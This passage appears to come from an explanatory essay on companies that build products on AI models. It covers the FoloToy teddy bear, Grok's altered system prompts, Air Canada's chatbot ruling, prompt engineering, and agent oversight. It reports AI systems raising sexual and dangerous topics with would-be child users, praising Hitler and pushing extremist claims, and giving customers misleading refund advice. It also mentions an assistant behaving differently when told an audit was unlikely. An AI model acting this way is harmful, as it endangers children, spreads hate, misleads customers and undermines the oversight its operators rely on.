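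The adult testers acknowledged that a child would be unlikely to use that word or ask the same follow-up questions. But the bear kept introducing new sexual topics by itself, and a child could easily ask about matches.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy after PIRG's report. OpenAI said in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* that its rules against endangering or sexualising minors apply to every developer and that "we monitor and enforce them". As far as is publicly known, neither OpenAI's monitoring nor FoloToy had found the problem before PIRG did. FoloToy had the better chance, because it knew that children would use the bear and could have found the problem as the researchers did, by talking to the bear for an hour.

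The bear soon had a model again after the suspension. AFP found that FoloToy's website now listed a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. An integrator that loses one supplier can switch to another. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, said in CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) that removing one product was "far from a systemic fix".

### Grok's new instructions

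xAI makes the model Grok and runs it as a chatbot on the social network X, so it is its own integrator. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. According to xAI, someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. The company promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring, and started publishing Grok's system prompts.

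In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, which put old instructions in Grok's prompt for 16 hours. One instruction was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another was to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and some of those posts were extremist.

This explanation comes from xAI, and the model presumably mattered too, since another model might have refused to praise Hitler whatever its prompt said. But in both incidents, the layer that integrators use to make a model safer made it worse. Unlike a clerk's misunderstanding, which spoils one order at a time, a bad line in a system prompt affects every conversation until somebody removes it.

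Publishing the prompts let outsiders read some of the new wording, including a line that encouraged "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, but outsiders had no power to stop the change. A more useful check would be to treat prompt changes like code changes, with a second person's approval and a set of test conversations before they go live. Unlike Knight Capital, xAI had a review process in May, but it failed because an employee could bypass it.

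### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

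Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it said suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It found in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website over another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

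We can learn little about language models from the decision, because Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the conversation happened around the time ChatGPT came out. The decision also doesn't bind other courts. But it makes it harder for a business to blame its software, which gives integrators a reason to test their chatbots. That reason is weak if each mistake costs a few hundred dollars and only customers who have a screenshot and the patience to pursue a claim are compensated.

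### Misuse that integrators find

All three incidents became public because they were failures. An integrator that blocks a fraudster or corrects a prompt before launch has little reason to announce it. To judge how well integrators do, we would need to compare how much misuse they report with how much the model companies find on their own.

No model company appears to have published such a count. The companies' public reports describe accounts they banned and campaigns their own investigators uncovered, but not how many began with a tip from an integrator. Even a count of tips would leave out anything integrators blocked but didn't report.

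A business that builds a product on an AI model has some reason not to report serious misuse of that product, because a report draws attention to weak safeguards and the business could lose access to the model. Model companies could encourage reports by treating businesses that come forward more leniently than those whose failures are exposed by outsiders.

### The rise and decline of the prompt specialist

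In early 2023, companies began hiring people whose whole job was to write instructions for AI models. Anthropic advertised for a "prompt engineer and librarian" at up to $335,000 a year. Nobody had much experience with the models at the time, which could give very different answers to two wordings of the same request.

A prompt specialist's job is mostly testing. One at an insurer might collect 200 old claims, have the model draft a letter for each, and mark every letter that promises money. The specialist then changes one instruction and reruns all 200, because a change that fixes one letter can spoil another. If a prompt fails in one conversation out of 50, someone who tries it five times has a 90% chance of seeing no problem. After 200 tries, the chance falls to about 2%.

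People without training in prompt writing tend to test a prompt only a few times. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues asked ten people to improve the instructions of a chatbot that talked users through a recipe. The participants worked mostly by trial and error. They drew broad conclusions from a single success or failure and expected the model to take instructions as a person would. Many were reluctant to include examples of good replies, which often work better than a description. The study is weak evidence about current practice because it was small and used a model from before ChatGPT, but the habit of testing too little doesn't depend on the model.

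A later experiment shows why testing a prompt only a few times can mislead. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, 2025) asked two OpenAI models the same difficult science questions 100 times with each version of a prompt. Saying "please" helped a lot on some questions and hurt on others, but made little difference on average. Someone who had tried only a few questions could have concluded that politeness was essential, or that it was harmful.

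By 2025, prompt engineering was disappearing as a separate job. *The Hottest AI Job of 2023 Is Already Obsolete* (Bousquette, 2025), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that searches for the role on the job site Indeed rose from 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 per million that April, then settled at 20 to 30 per million. In a Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, prompt engineer ranked second to last among the new roles their companies were considering. Models had become better at working out what people meant, and companies were training ordinary staff to write prompts.

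Skill at writing prompts still mattered as models improved, at least for images. In *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) had almost 1,900 people try to recreate a target image with one of two versions of OpenAI's image generator. People with the newer version got closer to the target. About half of their advantage came from the model, and the rest came from the better prompts they wrote for it. For some participants, software rewrote each prompt without telling them, which removed more than half of the newer version's advantage. The software's prompts worked less well than the amateurs' own, probably because it added details they didn't want.

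Models in 2026 need less help with phrasing, but a prompt's content can still change their behaviour enormously, as it did when Okamoto and colleagues told a purchasing assistant that an audit was unlikely. Omissions also matter, because coding agents almost never enforce a security policy that nobody has stated. Someone still has to know the policy, write it down and test whether the model follows it, and that person is now more likely to be a product manager, a nurse or an engineer than a prompt specialist.

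### More integrators, or none

*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) argues that AI agents make integrators more important. A chatbot that only answers questions needs a good prompt, but an agent that checks invoices against orders and prepares payments also needs access to several systems, limits on what it may change, and someone who knows, for example, that one supplier always sends its invoices twice. Koch and Wellbrock write that a business can buy the model but can't outsource this knowledge of how its own work gets done.

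A position paper about smaller companies suggests expanding an agent's powers in steps. At first the agent can only search and draft. Next it prepares records for a person to approve, and later it handles standard cases alone and hands off every exception. The paper also says each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. This is not yet normal. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey cited in the paper, 68% of organisations could not clearly tell their agents' activity from their employees'. The list of controls is reasonable, but the paper has no field study and no evidence of how many errors those controls stop.

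AI companies now place "forward-deployed engineers" with their customers to build agents into the customers' systems, a practice best known from the software company Palantir. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that advertisements for these jobs had risen by more than 800% between January and September, though from a low base. These engineers may be unusually good at catching problems, because they know the model and can watch the customer's staff at work. They can also report faults directly to the people who train the model. But their employer wants the customer to use more AI, which makes it harder for them to recommend against a project, as the specialists of 1980 were supposed to do. When the engineers leave, the customer also loses this check unless someone on its staff understands what they built.

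General-purpose agents may instead make many integrators unnecessary. Someone whose agent can browse the web, fill in forms and pay doesn't need a travel company's assistant to plan a holiday. The model company then writes the system prompt, checks the user's age and keeps the logs itself. For some products this could be an improvement. A large model company can afford more testing than a small toymaker, and when it finds a fault, it can fix it for every user.

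It knows much less about each task, however, and EU law leaves a gap in oversight. The AI Act does not count a person who uses AI for private purposes as a deployer. If the travel company ran the agent, it would be the deployer, and for a high-risk use it would eventually have to appoint a competent overseer. When a consumer runs the same agent privately, nobody has that duty, and the only person watching the agent is the consumer, who wanted to delegate the task.

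Businesses that deal with outside AI agents will still need their own controls. An airline has to decide whether a stranger's agent can change a booking, just as Robinhood confines customers' trading agents to a separate account. The airline's staff may spend less time writing instructions for their own assistant and more time limiting what other people's assistants can do.
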